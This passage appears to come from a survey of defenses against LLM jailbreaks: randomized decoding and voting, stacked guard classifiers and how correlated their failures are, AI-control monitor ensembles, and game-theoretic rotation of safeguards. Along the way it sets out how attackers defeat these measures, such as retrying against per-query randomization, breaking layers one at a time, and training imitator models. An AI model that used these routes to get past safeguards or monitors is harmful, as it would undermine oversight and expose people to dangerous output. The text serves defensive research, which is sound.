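Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retested AMRA while evaluating a competing defense of their own. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, four weight-editing attacks produced harm scores of only 0.04 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.85 without the defense. But only 54% of the protected model's responses were coherent, down from 99%. A model that writes gibberish is harmless for the wrong reason, so Brugere and colleagues combined the measures:

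score = (1 − harm) × (worst of three quality measures) × (share of exam accuracy retained).

The quality measures were coherence, directness and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The seven models with an AMRA score averaged 0.378 with AMRA and 0.448 with no defense. Random internal signals can evidently harm a model more than they protect it. Brugere and colleagues used AMRA's default settings, which Truong had tuned on other models, so better tuning might reduce the damage.

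### A new draw for every request

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) describes one of the first defenses to randomize language models for each request. It collected answers from several chatbots, filtered out unsafe or unresponsive ones and chose at random among the rest. In a test with eight chatbots, attack success fell from 37.5% to 0% and refusals from 50% to 0%. The filter probably accounts for much of the improvement, because random choice alone would still return a harmful answer whenever it selected a chatbot that gave one.

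Without a filter, choosing a model at random gives attacks their average success rate across the models. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time on the strongest model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and 44% on average across all ten, so a defender who chose among the ten at random would have done much worse than one who always used o1-mini. One method succeeded more than 90% of the time on six models and 5% or less on the other four. Against a model drawn at random for each try, it would succeed 58% of the time on the first try and 82% within two.

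These figures are probably too high for a single copied prompt, because the researchers ran the attacks separately on each model. In another test, they built prompts on one model and sent them unchanged to others. Those prompts succeeded 22% of the time on average, with rates from 4% to 43% depending on the method. Choosing among models at random would stop many copied prompts on the first try, but the developer would have to maintain several models that are about equally strong.

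**Decoding settings.** Keeping one model and varying how it picks its words takes fewer resources than using several models. The model calculates a score z_i for each possible next token and chooses token i with a probability proportional to exp(z_i/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Other settings restrict the choice to the most likely tokens.

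In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) tested many combinations of these settings against known jailbreaks. For each new request, they drew a combination at random, favoring those that had resisted the jailbreaks better. They also drew the system prompt from a pool that ChatGPT had helped reword. On five small open-weight models, attack success fell from 74% to as low as 0%, and the method beat six other defenses on three of the models. However, the attackers prepared their prompts on a different model and had no access to the target.

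Random settings can even help an attacker who can retry. Suppose a model's first word begins either a refusal or an answer, and at a temperature of 1 it begins a refusal 90% of the time. At a temperature of 2, that falls to 75%, so the attacker's chance rises from 10% to 25%. At 0.5, the attacker's chance is about 1%. If a defender varies the temperature, some of the attacker's attempts will run at the weakest setting. Chen, Guo and Yan tried to avoid weak settings by testing settings beforehand, but one that resists known jailbreaks may be weak against a new one. They also describe an existing attack that searches for the settings at which a model is most likely to comply.

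SmoothLLM, a defense from 2023, makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the user gets a random answer from the majority. Strings found by automated search often stop working when a few characters change, while an ordinary question usually stays readable. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024) ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and changed a tenth of the characters. Their own version adds noise to the numbers that represent the words. To save computation, it votes on each of only the first 20 tokens, since a response that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

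Majority voting over noisy copies of a prompt makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed if it rarely works on a single copy, but more likely to succeed if it works reliably. If each of ten copies independently has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least six do is only 0.015%. If a fluent jailbreak raises the chance for each copy to 80%, at least six answers will be harmful 97% of the time.

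In the 2026 tests by Mia and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced the average success rate of nine attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B only from 34% to 20%. Success fell from 40% to 6% for requests written in a cipher, but only from 62% to 60% for requests disguised as programming tasks. On Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothLLM increased the average response time from 72 to 825 seconds. That model also answered 11.5% of plainly harmful requests, up from 3.7%, perhaps because the noise obscured words that would otherwise have triggered a refusal.

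A fixed reminder of the safety instructions, which uses no randomness, did better on Llama. It reduced the average success rate of the nine attack methods to 6% and added about one second per response, but false refusals rose from 8% to 22%.

A developer could also assemble the system prompt at random from interchangeable passages. Five passages with four wordings each would give 4^5 = 1,024 prompts, or ten bits of entropy. But a jailbreak that doesn't depend on the wording would work against all of them. How much a system prompt helps also depends on the model. A safety reminder tested by Xu, Hu and colleagues cut the success of all 13 attack methods by more than 60% on Llama-3-8B, but on Mistral-7B it cut the success of seven of them by less than 20%.

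*AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes rewriting each user's prompt according to a hidden rule before the model reads it. The experiments cover only attackers who are unaware of the defense, not those who know it exists or those who also know the rule. The researchers claim no robustness against attackers who know the rule. Many published defenses have failed when tested against attacks adapted to them.

### What repetition does

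If a defense is randomized again for every request, an attacker can keep trying, like someone guessing a memory address that changes after every guess. If each try has an independent 0.1 probability of success, the probability that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. The table shows how quickly low success rates add up over repeated tries.

| Chance per try | Within 20 tries | Within 100 tries |
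|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

A published attack success rate of 10% could mean that every jailbreak works on one try in ten, so an attacker who keeps trying will nearly always succeed. It could also mean that one jailbreak in ten always works and the rest never do, so repeating a failed one is pointless. A test that collects only one answer to each prompt can't distinguish these cases.

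Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to each prompt and rated how harmful and helpful each one was. They used the average rating to measure a jailbreak's strength and the highest rating to measure its success. The highest rating matters more to someone who wants one set of instructions and can keep asking.

Attackers can also vary the prompt between tries. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how consistently each attack method worked, using ten different prompts for each of twelve harmful questions. With one method, which uses a language model to rewrite requests, some prompts succeeded and others failed on every question. Anyone who tried all ten prompts would therefore have got an answer to every question, even though the method looked unreliable.

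### Fixed or fresh variants?

When each account is assigned one model variant, attackers can't reach a different variant by retrying on the same account. Suppose a developer has ten equally common variants, and a published jailbreak always works on one and never on the others. A thousand people each try it twenty times on one account. If the variant is chosen at random for each query, about 880 of them succeed at least once. With per-account assignment, only about 100 do, unless the others open new accounts.

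The advantage shrinks if the other variants resist the jailbreak but aren't immune to it. A fixed variant still picks its words partly at random, so each try can produce a different answer. If the jailbreak works on 1% of tries against the other nine variants, about 160 more of the thousand people succeed within twenty tries.

A fixed variant is also easier to study. Suppose an attacker changes the jailbreak so that it also beats a second variant. On an account with that variant, one try shows the improvement, because the original jailbreak always failed there. With per-query randomization, the success rate only rises from 10% to 20%. To detect this difference reliably, the attacker would need about 200 tries with each version of the jailbreak, and account monitoring has a good chance of flagging that many. However, an attacker who wants only one answer doesn't need a better jailbreak, since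 the original takes ten tries on average to succeed.

Per-query randomization is therefore better at slowing people who develop jailbreaks, while per-account assignment is better at limiting how many others can copy them. Neither helps much against a jailbreak that works on every variant. An attacker facing per-query randomization can look for such a jailbreak by testing which prompts work best on average, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomized image classifiers.

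Attackers can do some of this work without sending harmful requests. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it wouldn't forget its safety training. Jailbreaks built on the imitator then transferred better to the model it had copied. The experiments used three pairs of open-weight models, but someone with an ordinary account could also collect harmless answers from a fixed variant. Monitoring for harmful requests would not detect this. Under per-query randomization, the imitator would learn from a mixture of variants, which might make it a poorer copy of any single variant or might lead the attacker towards jailbreaks that work on all of them.

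## Do stacked safeguards fail on different inputs?

A developer can run several safeguards on each request, instead of choosing one, and answer only if all of them let the request through. Engineers call this defense in depth, and how well it works depends on whether the layers fail at the same time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion times. If the layers always fail in the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, which is no better than a single layer.

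### The correlation between two safeguards

Suppose a set of attack prompts gets past one safeguard with probability p1 and past another with probability p2. The probability that a prompt gets past both is

joint breach = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the safeguards fail on exactly the same prompts. The formula is exact as long as both safeguards receive the same prompts.

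If two safeguards each let through 10% of prompts and fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, they let through 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%. The second safeguard then reduces breaches by about a third instead of nine-tenths, which may still make it worth adding.

A low correlation can be misleading when one safeguard is much stronger than the other. If p1 and p2 are the breach rates and p1 is the smaller, ρ can't exceed √(p1(1 − p2)/(p2(1 − p1))). With breach rates of 3% and 74%, ρ is only about 0.10 even if every prompt that beats the stronger safeguard also beats the weaker one.

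### Three measurements of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used automated attacks that took each defense into account, tried to obtain 100 kinds of harmful behavior, and repeated every attack three times with different random choices. They distinguish three measurements:

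- **Shared behaviors.** The attacker works on each safeguard separately, and the researchers compare which of the 100 behaviors the attacker obtained.
- **Shared prompts.** Both safeguards receive the same prompts, and the researchers compare which ones get through. Only this measurement fits the formula above.
- **The assembled stack.** The attacker works on all the safeguards running together, as in a real product.

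Tests of shared behaviors, shared prompts, and the assembled stack can't replace one another. Two safeguards can fail on the same behavior without failing on the same prompts, because an attacker may get that behavior past each one with a very different prompt that the other would have blocked. Testing the same prompts on each safeguard separately also reveals little about the assembled stack, because an attacker who faces both can look for a new prompt that beats both. Some safeguards also change the prompt, so the next safeguard receives text that wasn't in the separate tests.

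### Comparing safeguards with no safeguard at all

One of the seven safeguards, a guard classifier with eight billion parameters, blocked nearly everything in the main attack on Vicuna. Among the other six, the correlations for shared behaviors ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which suggests that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

But the attack may succeed on the same behaviors whatever the safeguard. To check this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard. The results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.620, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the fifteen pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, and the uncertainty interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide. No pair of safeguards could therefore be distinguished from two attacks on an unprotected model.

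Most of the correlation came from differences in how easily Vicuna produced each behavior. Adjusting for these differences reduced the average correlation among the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The differences explained 83% of the correlation when estimated with another statistical method. Hard inputs made separate defenses fail together, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The results for Llama-2 are less clear because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviors when the model was unprotected. Difficulty explained 34% of the correlation. The correlations between unprotected runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide a range to be a useful baseline for the pairs. After two repetitions, the only baseline value was 0.50, which no pair exceeded. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have drawn a confident conclusion that the third repetition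 overturned.

In the test with shared prompts, several safeguards blocked almost nothing. Of 800 attack prompts sent to Vicuna, two safeguards blocked none, so they failed on exactly the same prompts. Two others blocked 7 and 30, while the guard classifier blocked 786. A safeguard can also block many prompts without preventing many successful attacks. On Llama-2, a probe reading the model's middle layer blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

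### Attacking the whole stack

With all seven safeguards in place, the attack on Vicuna succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 3% with the guard classifier alone. This difference is too small to be meaningful, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six together. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% against the strongest of the six alone. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

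A developer might try to predict these results by counting the behaviors on which all the safeguards had failed separately. For the six-safeguard stack, this gives 47%, which is too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the attack probably explains part of it. Two attacks on unprotected Vicuna, each successful on 74% of behaviors with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on

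0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%.

Counting failures from separate attacks would make two safeguards that did nothing appear to reduce breaches from 74% to 67%. For three of the four pairs, the prediction was between 65% and 67%.

On Llama-2, the full stack withstood all 300 attempts, though it also refused every harmless request in the test.

### Different attacks, different best safeguards

The results so far come from an attack that recombines stock sentences. Alotaibi and Ahmed also used an attack in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its requests. This second attack typically tried 24 prompts per behavior instead of 720, and was much less successful against unprotected Vicuna. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

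| Safeguard on Vicuna | Recombined sentences | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Check for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |

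The guard classifier reduced the success rate of the sentence-recombining attack from 74% to 3%, but that of the rewriting attack only from 22% to 19%. The system prompt, by contrast, cut the success rate of the rewriting attack by two-thirds but did not help against recombined sentences. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that contained a nonsensical string from an automated search, but none of the fluent prompts.

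This is an argument for stacking, since a developer can't know which method an attacker will choose. A single classifier's low breach rate may mean only that nobody has tried the right attack. However, the figures for stacks come from the sentence-recombining attack, so they don't show how well the guard classifier and the system prompt would work together against rewriting.

The correlations in the study were well above zero, so the safeguards did not fail independently. Stacking them may still help, because positively correlated safeguards can catch some of each other's misses. The study tested only small models from 2023 and attacks limited to single exchanges. Its method works worst for the strongest safeguards, because they fail too rarely for their shared failures to be measured.

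### Guards from different developers

Combining guard models from several companies may not produce independent failures, because the models often have common origins. According to a table in *TRACE* (2026), NemotronGuard and one version of Llama Guard 3 both started from Llama 3.1, and ShieldGemma's training data included a public dataset also used for several versions of Llama Guard.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents miss the same dangerous action, such as deleting a database. The checks were language models acting as judges and 174 fixed rules that search for suspicious text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions. The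 rules and one of those judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two judges were worth ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and a judge were worth about two. Judges from different companies did no better than judges from the same company once Yang excluded a judge whose version and settings nobody had recorded.

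Fixed rules are only a partial solution, since they missed 53% of dangerous actions in areas they were not written for. When Yang added more rules, they missed a fifth fewer actions overall but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. On another team's test set, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that avoids them.

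Panels of models show similar overlap on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, and their nine votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes.

Disagreement between models isn't necessarily useful either. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, asked 24 open-weight models from nine separate pretraining lineages to find deliberate backdoors in programs. The better models agreed more because they found the same real backdoors, while weak models often disagreed because they made different mistakes. Among equally skilled models, mixing lineages brought no detectable improvement. Ensembles also improved less on their best member as the members became more skilled, and choosing members for low correlation never beat using the best model alone.

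Mixing monitors can still help when each one is weak or must be cheap. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* describes twelve monitors built from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, using different prompts and training. According to Jha, about 95% of mixed groups of five did better than one call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. But the groups didn't consistently beat the much stronger GPT-5.1, so a developer who can afford a much better monitor may gain more from it than from adding several weak ones.

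Detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, have partly different weaknesses. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that some detectors missed attacks inside long structured documents, while others raised false alarms on harmless text. But the detectors' misses were most concentrated in one category of hidden, tricky inputs. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve detectors, including ensembles, on attacks against web-browsing agents. Combining detectors caught more attacks and slightly increased false alarms. Detectors largely failed, though, when attacks contained no explicit instructions or used invisible changes to images, and some attacks escaped both text and image detectors.

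### Guards and the model they protect

A guard classifier also has to catch requests that the protected model fails to refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard classifier blocked 98% of undisguised harmful requests, but Vicuna without any safeguard gave harmful answers to only 7% of them, so most of the blocks did not prevent a harmful answer.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested guards on 105 harmful requests that a model had answered. Llama Guard 3 caught about 5% of them. After further training on reworded harmful and harmless requests, it caught about 90%, but it also blocked more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Training a guard on the protected model's failures can evidently reduce how often both fail on the same request, at least for the kinds of rewording in its training data.

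Adding a monitor that reads a model's activations may not solve this problem. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that such monitors caught harmful requests no better than the model's own refusals did at the same false-alarm rate. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the middle-layer probe blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the prompts from the sentence-recombining attack.

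Anthropic had better results with a probe that reads all of a model's layers. Its researchers tested combinations of safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The probe and a small external classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two external classifiers did together. The scores of the probe and the small classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, even though their training data was similar. The benefit may be smaller against new attacks, because the researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the test exchanges themselves, and the attackers had not adapted to the combinations.

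In its production system, Anthropic combines the two scores for every exchange that the probe passes on to the classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

This differs from a stack in which any layer can block a request. A low probe score can outweigh a high classifier score, and a jailbreak that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the probe send about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, roughly a hundred times as much as the system blocks. In about 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions.

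Safeguards can also work at different stages of a model's development. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined filtering dangerous material out of the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content. The combination was better than filtering alone at resisting attacks that put examples in the prompt or manipulated the model's activations. Adding circuit breaking helped little, if at all, when attackers retrained the model.

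### Breaking one layer at a time

Even if layers fail independently, an attacker may not have to beat them all at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier research in which attackers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Suppose two independent layers each let through one in 100 of an attacker's attempts. If the attacker sees only whether the whole stack failed, finding a jailbreak takes 10,000 attempts on average. If the responses show which layer blocked each attempt, and the attacker can beat the layers separately and combine the solutions, it takes about 200. Each extra layer then adds to the number of attempts instead of multiplying it, so the stack loses much of its value.

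## How should a defender mix and rotate its safeguards?

A developer who can't run every safeguard on every request has to decide which to use and when to replace it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to calculate both.

Suppose a developer has two safeguards, A and B, and attackers have two jailbreaks, a and b, with these success rates:

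| | Against safeguard A | Against safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a | 90% | 10% |
| Jailbreak b | 20% | 70% |

If the developer always uses A, attackers will use jailbreak a and succeed 90% of the time. If the developer always uses B, they will use b and succeed 70% of the time. B is therefore the best fixed choice.

The developer can do better with a mixed strategy, choosing between A and B at random with fixed probabilities. If the developer uses A with probability x, jailbreak a succeeds with probability 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, and jailbreak b with probability 0.2x + 0.7(1 − x) = 0.7 − 0.5x. Attackers will pick whichever jailbreak is more likely to succeed. Using A more often helps jailbreak a and hurts b, so the best mix makes their success rates equal, at x = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Both jailbreaks then succeed about 47% of the time. With an even split, attackers would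 use jailbreak a and succeed 50% of the time.

Now suppose attackers find jailbreak c, which beats either safeguard 60% of the time. No mix can lower that rate, so mixing now reduces the attackers' success rate by only 10 percentage points compared with always using B, instead of 23. Mixing helps less the better attacks transfer, and if jailbreak c worked 70% of the time, mixing would gain nothing.

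These figures are for a single try. If the developer picks a safeguard at random for each request, an attacker who keeps trying will soon get past a defense that fails 47% of the time. The calculation also requires the developer to know every jailbreak and its success rates, and attackers may have one that the developer has never seen.

### When attackers know the mix

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other observes it before responding. This model suits security because a defender deploys a system before anyone can attack it, and attackers can then study it. In the example, attackers who learn that the developer uses A 46% of the time gain nothing, because both jailbreaks work equally well against that mix. The developer only has to keep each draw secret.

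Adding more variants to a mix can weaken it. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, calculated the best mix for a website with four configurations, which paired Python or PHP code with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. They took known flaws from a public database, scored the damage each could do, and assumed three types of attacker with different skills. When the site used all four configurations equally, it lost 5 points on average to the attackers' best choices. The best mix used only the two PostgreSQL configurations, each half the time, and reduced the average loss to 3.25 points.

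Switching also has a cost. The site's administrators rated a change of programming language at 2 points, a change of database at 5 or 6, and a change of both at 9 or 10, because changing databases means converting and copying all the data. If the site uses configuration i with probability x_i, and switching from i to j costs K_ij, the expected cost of each change is

Σ K_ij·x_i·x_j.

This is 4.25 points for the even mix but only 1 point for the best mix, which never changes databases. The safest mix also happened to be easy to rotate, which Sengupta and colleagues attribute to luck.

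The defender also has to estimate how common each type of attacker is. When the researchers varied these estimates, the calculated mix did on average about 6% worse than the best possible mix, while the even mix did 88% worse. The largest losses came from underestimating the share of unskilled attackers.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework* applies a similar model to jailbreaks.

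In this 2025 framework, simulated attackers explore variations of a prompt by random search, while a defending agent predicts and blocks the promising ones until no nearby variation helps the attackers much. This balance holds only among nearby variations, so a very different prompt may still work.

### Measuring how little attacks transfer

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, used the same kind of game for image classifiers and introduced a measure called differential immunity. Suppose attack u fools the most vulnerable classifier on H_u percent of images and the most resistant one on L_u percent. The differential immunity of the whole set is then

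δ = min_u (H_u − L_u + 1)/(H_u + 1).

The fraction is close to 1 if the attack beats one classifier and fails against another, and close to 0 if it works equally well on all of them. Differential immunity is the lowest fraction for any attack. Safeguards A and B have a differential immunity of 0.72 against jailbreaks a and b, but only 0.02 once attackers also have jailbreak c.

The measure can be misleading for large sets because it uses only the two extremes. For example, an attack that always beats 49 of 50 classifiers and never beats the last one gets a perfect 1.

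Three classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a different design, had a differential immunity of only 0.29. The most damaging attack on each classifier fooled it 88 to 98% of the time. Choosing among the three with equal probability reduced this to 76%, and the best mix reduced it to about 70%. Six classifiers of everyday images had a differential immunity of 0.34. The best mix used four of the six and labeled 42% of altered images correctly, compared with at most 22% for any single classifier.

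An even mix can also be worse than using the best classifier alone. Sengupta and colleagues trained the digit classifiers to resist attacks and then added a stronger attack. According to their table of success rates, attacks would succeed 20% of the time against the best classifier alone, 23% against an even mix and 16% against the best mix. But they tried the stronger attack on only 20 images, so a single image changes its success rate by five points.

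Their game also takes honest users into account. It maximizes

α × (accuracy under attack) + (1 − α) × (ordinary accuracy),

where α is the probability that a user is an attacker. If α is 0, the defender should always use the most accurate classifier, and mixing starts to pay only as α rises. Nearly all users of a language model are honest, so a developer who set α to the true share of attackers would hardly ever mix. Since one successful attack can do far more harm than one false refusal, α should also reflect the amount of harm.

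The measured benefits are probably too high, because each attack targeted a single classifier. Athalye and colleagues showed that attackers can optimize an image against the average of many random choices, which can produce a single image that works across many of them. Adding an attack to the list of tested attacks can only lower differential immunity or leave it unchanged.

### When does rotation pay?

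*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models the timing of defenses as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time, at a cost, but neither sees the other's moves until making one of their own. A player's score is the share of time they spend in control minus the average cost of their moves over time.

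Suppose breaking a safeguard costs an attacker as much as ten days of control are worth, and replacing it costs the defender two days' worth. If the defender replaces the safeguard at regular intervals and the attacker can't tell when, the attacker keeps control for at most half an interval on average, so attacking yields no profit at intervals of 20 days or less. Replacing the safeguard every 20 days costs the defender 2/20, or 10%, of the value of permanent control. If each replacement cost 20 days' worth, rotation would cost as much as permanent control is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make replacing a safeguard much cheaper than breaking it.

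A regular schedule works less well if attackers can see when the last change happened. They can then attack right after each change and keep control for almost the whole interval, so the defender has to rotate every 10 days instead of every 20. Random intervals help when attackers have to guess when the next change will happen. But jailbreak users notice a change as soon as their jailbreak fails, and can start looking for a new one immediately.

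*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) extends FlipIt to attackers who need time to succeed and who learn from success. The defender can use a "take", which regains control but lets attackers keep what they have learned, or a "morph", which requires more resources but makes that knowledge useless. For an AI developer, closing an account is like a take, and switching to a new safeguard is like a morph.

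In two of the paper's examples, the defender loses 1 unit of time for each take and 3 for each morph, and attackers who can reuse their knowledge need 10 units on average to succeed again. The table gives the defender's score when the defender moves just often enough to make attacks unprofitable. A score of 1 would mean permanent control with no time lost to moves.

| Average time to break a fresh variant | Score with takes only | Score with morphs only |
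|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 20 units | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Morphing is worthwhile when a fresh variant takes ten times as long to break as a familiar one, but not when it takes only twice as long. Jones and colleagues found many settings in which morphing added nothing. The best strategy often jumped from never morphing to morphing as often as possible. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, even found settings in which a moving-target defense reduced security.

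A morph in this model erases everything the attackers know, but switching to a new language-model safeguard may not. Chang and colleagues found that variants that differ only in the order of their safety training share most of their jailbreaks, so a developer who rotated among them would put in the effort of a morph and get little more than the benefit of a take.

Both games assume that attackers want to stay in control. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this from a one-time mission. Someone who wants a single set of instructions doesn't mind losing access the next day. Both games also have only one attacker. If 1,000 people shared a jailbreak and each valued access as much as the attacker in the example, the defender would have to rotate its safeguards every 29 minutes, rather than every 20 days, to discourage them from looking for another.

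Chen and colleagues found that having more variants slowed attackers in their simulated networks, especially when the defender switched variants after detecting an attack.

### All at once or one at a time?

A developer with several safeguards can change them together or at different times. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues) extended FlipIt to several resources and found that the better choice depends on how many of the resources attackers need to control. The defender should change them independently if attackers need all of them, as with a stack of safeguards, and together if attackers need only one, as with variants that all guard the same model.

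Suppose there are two resources, and both sides move equally often at random times. The formulas in *FlipThem* then give these results when attackers choose the better of attacking both resources together or separately:

| What attackers need | Share of time in control if the defender changes both together | If the defender changes them independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both resources | 50% | 33% |
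| Either resource | 67% | 75% |

Changing the two layers of a stack independently makes it hard for attackers to keep both compromised at once, because they often lose access to one while they still have the other. With interchangeable variants, independent changes often leave in use an old variant that attackers have already broken.

### Should a developer reveal that a model is defended?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) used game theory to measure how much security a defender loses by being transparent. They tested nine attacks across 181 image classifiers, some of which had defenses against altered images. The attackers built each attack on a substitute classifier, then tried it on the target.

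Attacks generally worked better when the substitute matched the target. On one set of images, attacks built on undefended substitutes raised the error rate of defended classifiers by at most 5 percentage points. The best attack built on a defended substitute raised it by 17 points. Attackers therefore benefit from knowing whether the target has a defense.

For one attack on another set of images, the targets had these error rates:

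| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

An owner who announces a defended classifier and always uses it has an error rate of 36.4%. Secretly using an undefended one 21.5% of the time can reduce this to 36.1%, because attackers can't be sure of matching the target and undefended classifiers make fewer mistakes on ordinary images. Announcing the classifier made the owner worse off in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image set, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points.

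Even this small loss arises because the game requires the open owner to announce one type of classifier and use it every time. An owner who could announce the 21.5% and keep each draw secret would do as well as a secretive one, as with safeguards A and B. The study therefore measures the loss from giving up the mix, and its results are no reason to hide the probabilities.

Leaving out the defense some of the time makes sense only when the goal is a low average error rate. If a developer sent a fifth of requests to a language model without safeguards, attackers could repeat a harmful request until it got through.

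### One weak variant can be enough

Copies of a program usually protect different people, so a weakness in one copy may harm its owner but leaves the other owners no worse off. But copies of a language model all protect the same capability, so an attacker who wants dangerous instructions can get them from any weak copy.

Suppose a developer makes 50 variants of a safeguard, and each has an independent 5% chance of being weak enough for attackers to break. The chance that at least one is weak is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

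| | One safeguard for everyone | 50 variants, equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of accounts with a weak safeguard | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one account has a weak safeguard | 5% | 92% |

The first row matters more to a software vendor, as in the monoculture debate. The second row matters more to an AI developer if a single harmful answer can be copied and shared, in which case variation greatly increases the risk.

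The 92% figure assumes that the variants' weaknesses are independent. If the variants share all their weaknesses, the chance falls to 5%, but they then provide no diversity. The figure also assumes that attackers can reach and test all 50 variants, which account limits can prevent.

If the developer assigns each account a fixed variant, an attacker with one account has a 5% chance of getting a weak one, the same as with a single safeguard for everyone. With accounts on m different variants, the chance of getting at least one weak variant is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 14% for three variants, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Account limits therefore have to work against groups as well as individuals, because ten people with one account each can test as many variants as one person with ten accounts. Account limits help much less under per-query randomization, where a single account can reach every variant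 by retrying.

Giving half of all accounts safeguard A and the other half B was better than giving every account B against a single try, but it is worse against an attacker who can reach both safeguards. Suppose an attacker with one account of each kind tries jailbreaks a and b on both. If the results are independent, at least one attempt succeeds 98% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9). If every account has B, at least one of the two jailbreaks succeeds only 73% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.3).

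A developer who can't enforce account limits therefore needs every variant to be strong. Bringing the 92% back down to 5% would require cutting each of the 50 variants' chance of being weak from 5% to about 0.1%.

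## What do many different safeguards cost in testing, consistency and trust?

A developer who needs every variant to be strong also has to test every variant. Suppose a safeguard fails on a share p of harmful requests. The chance that it blocks n independent, randomly chosen requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

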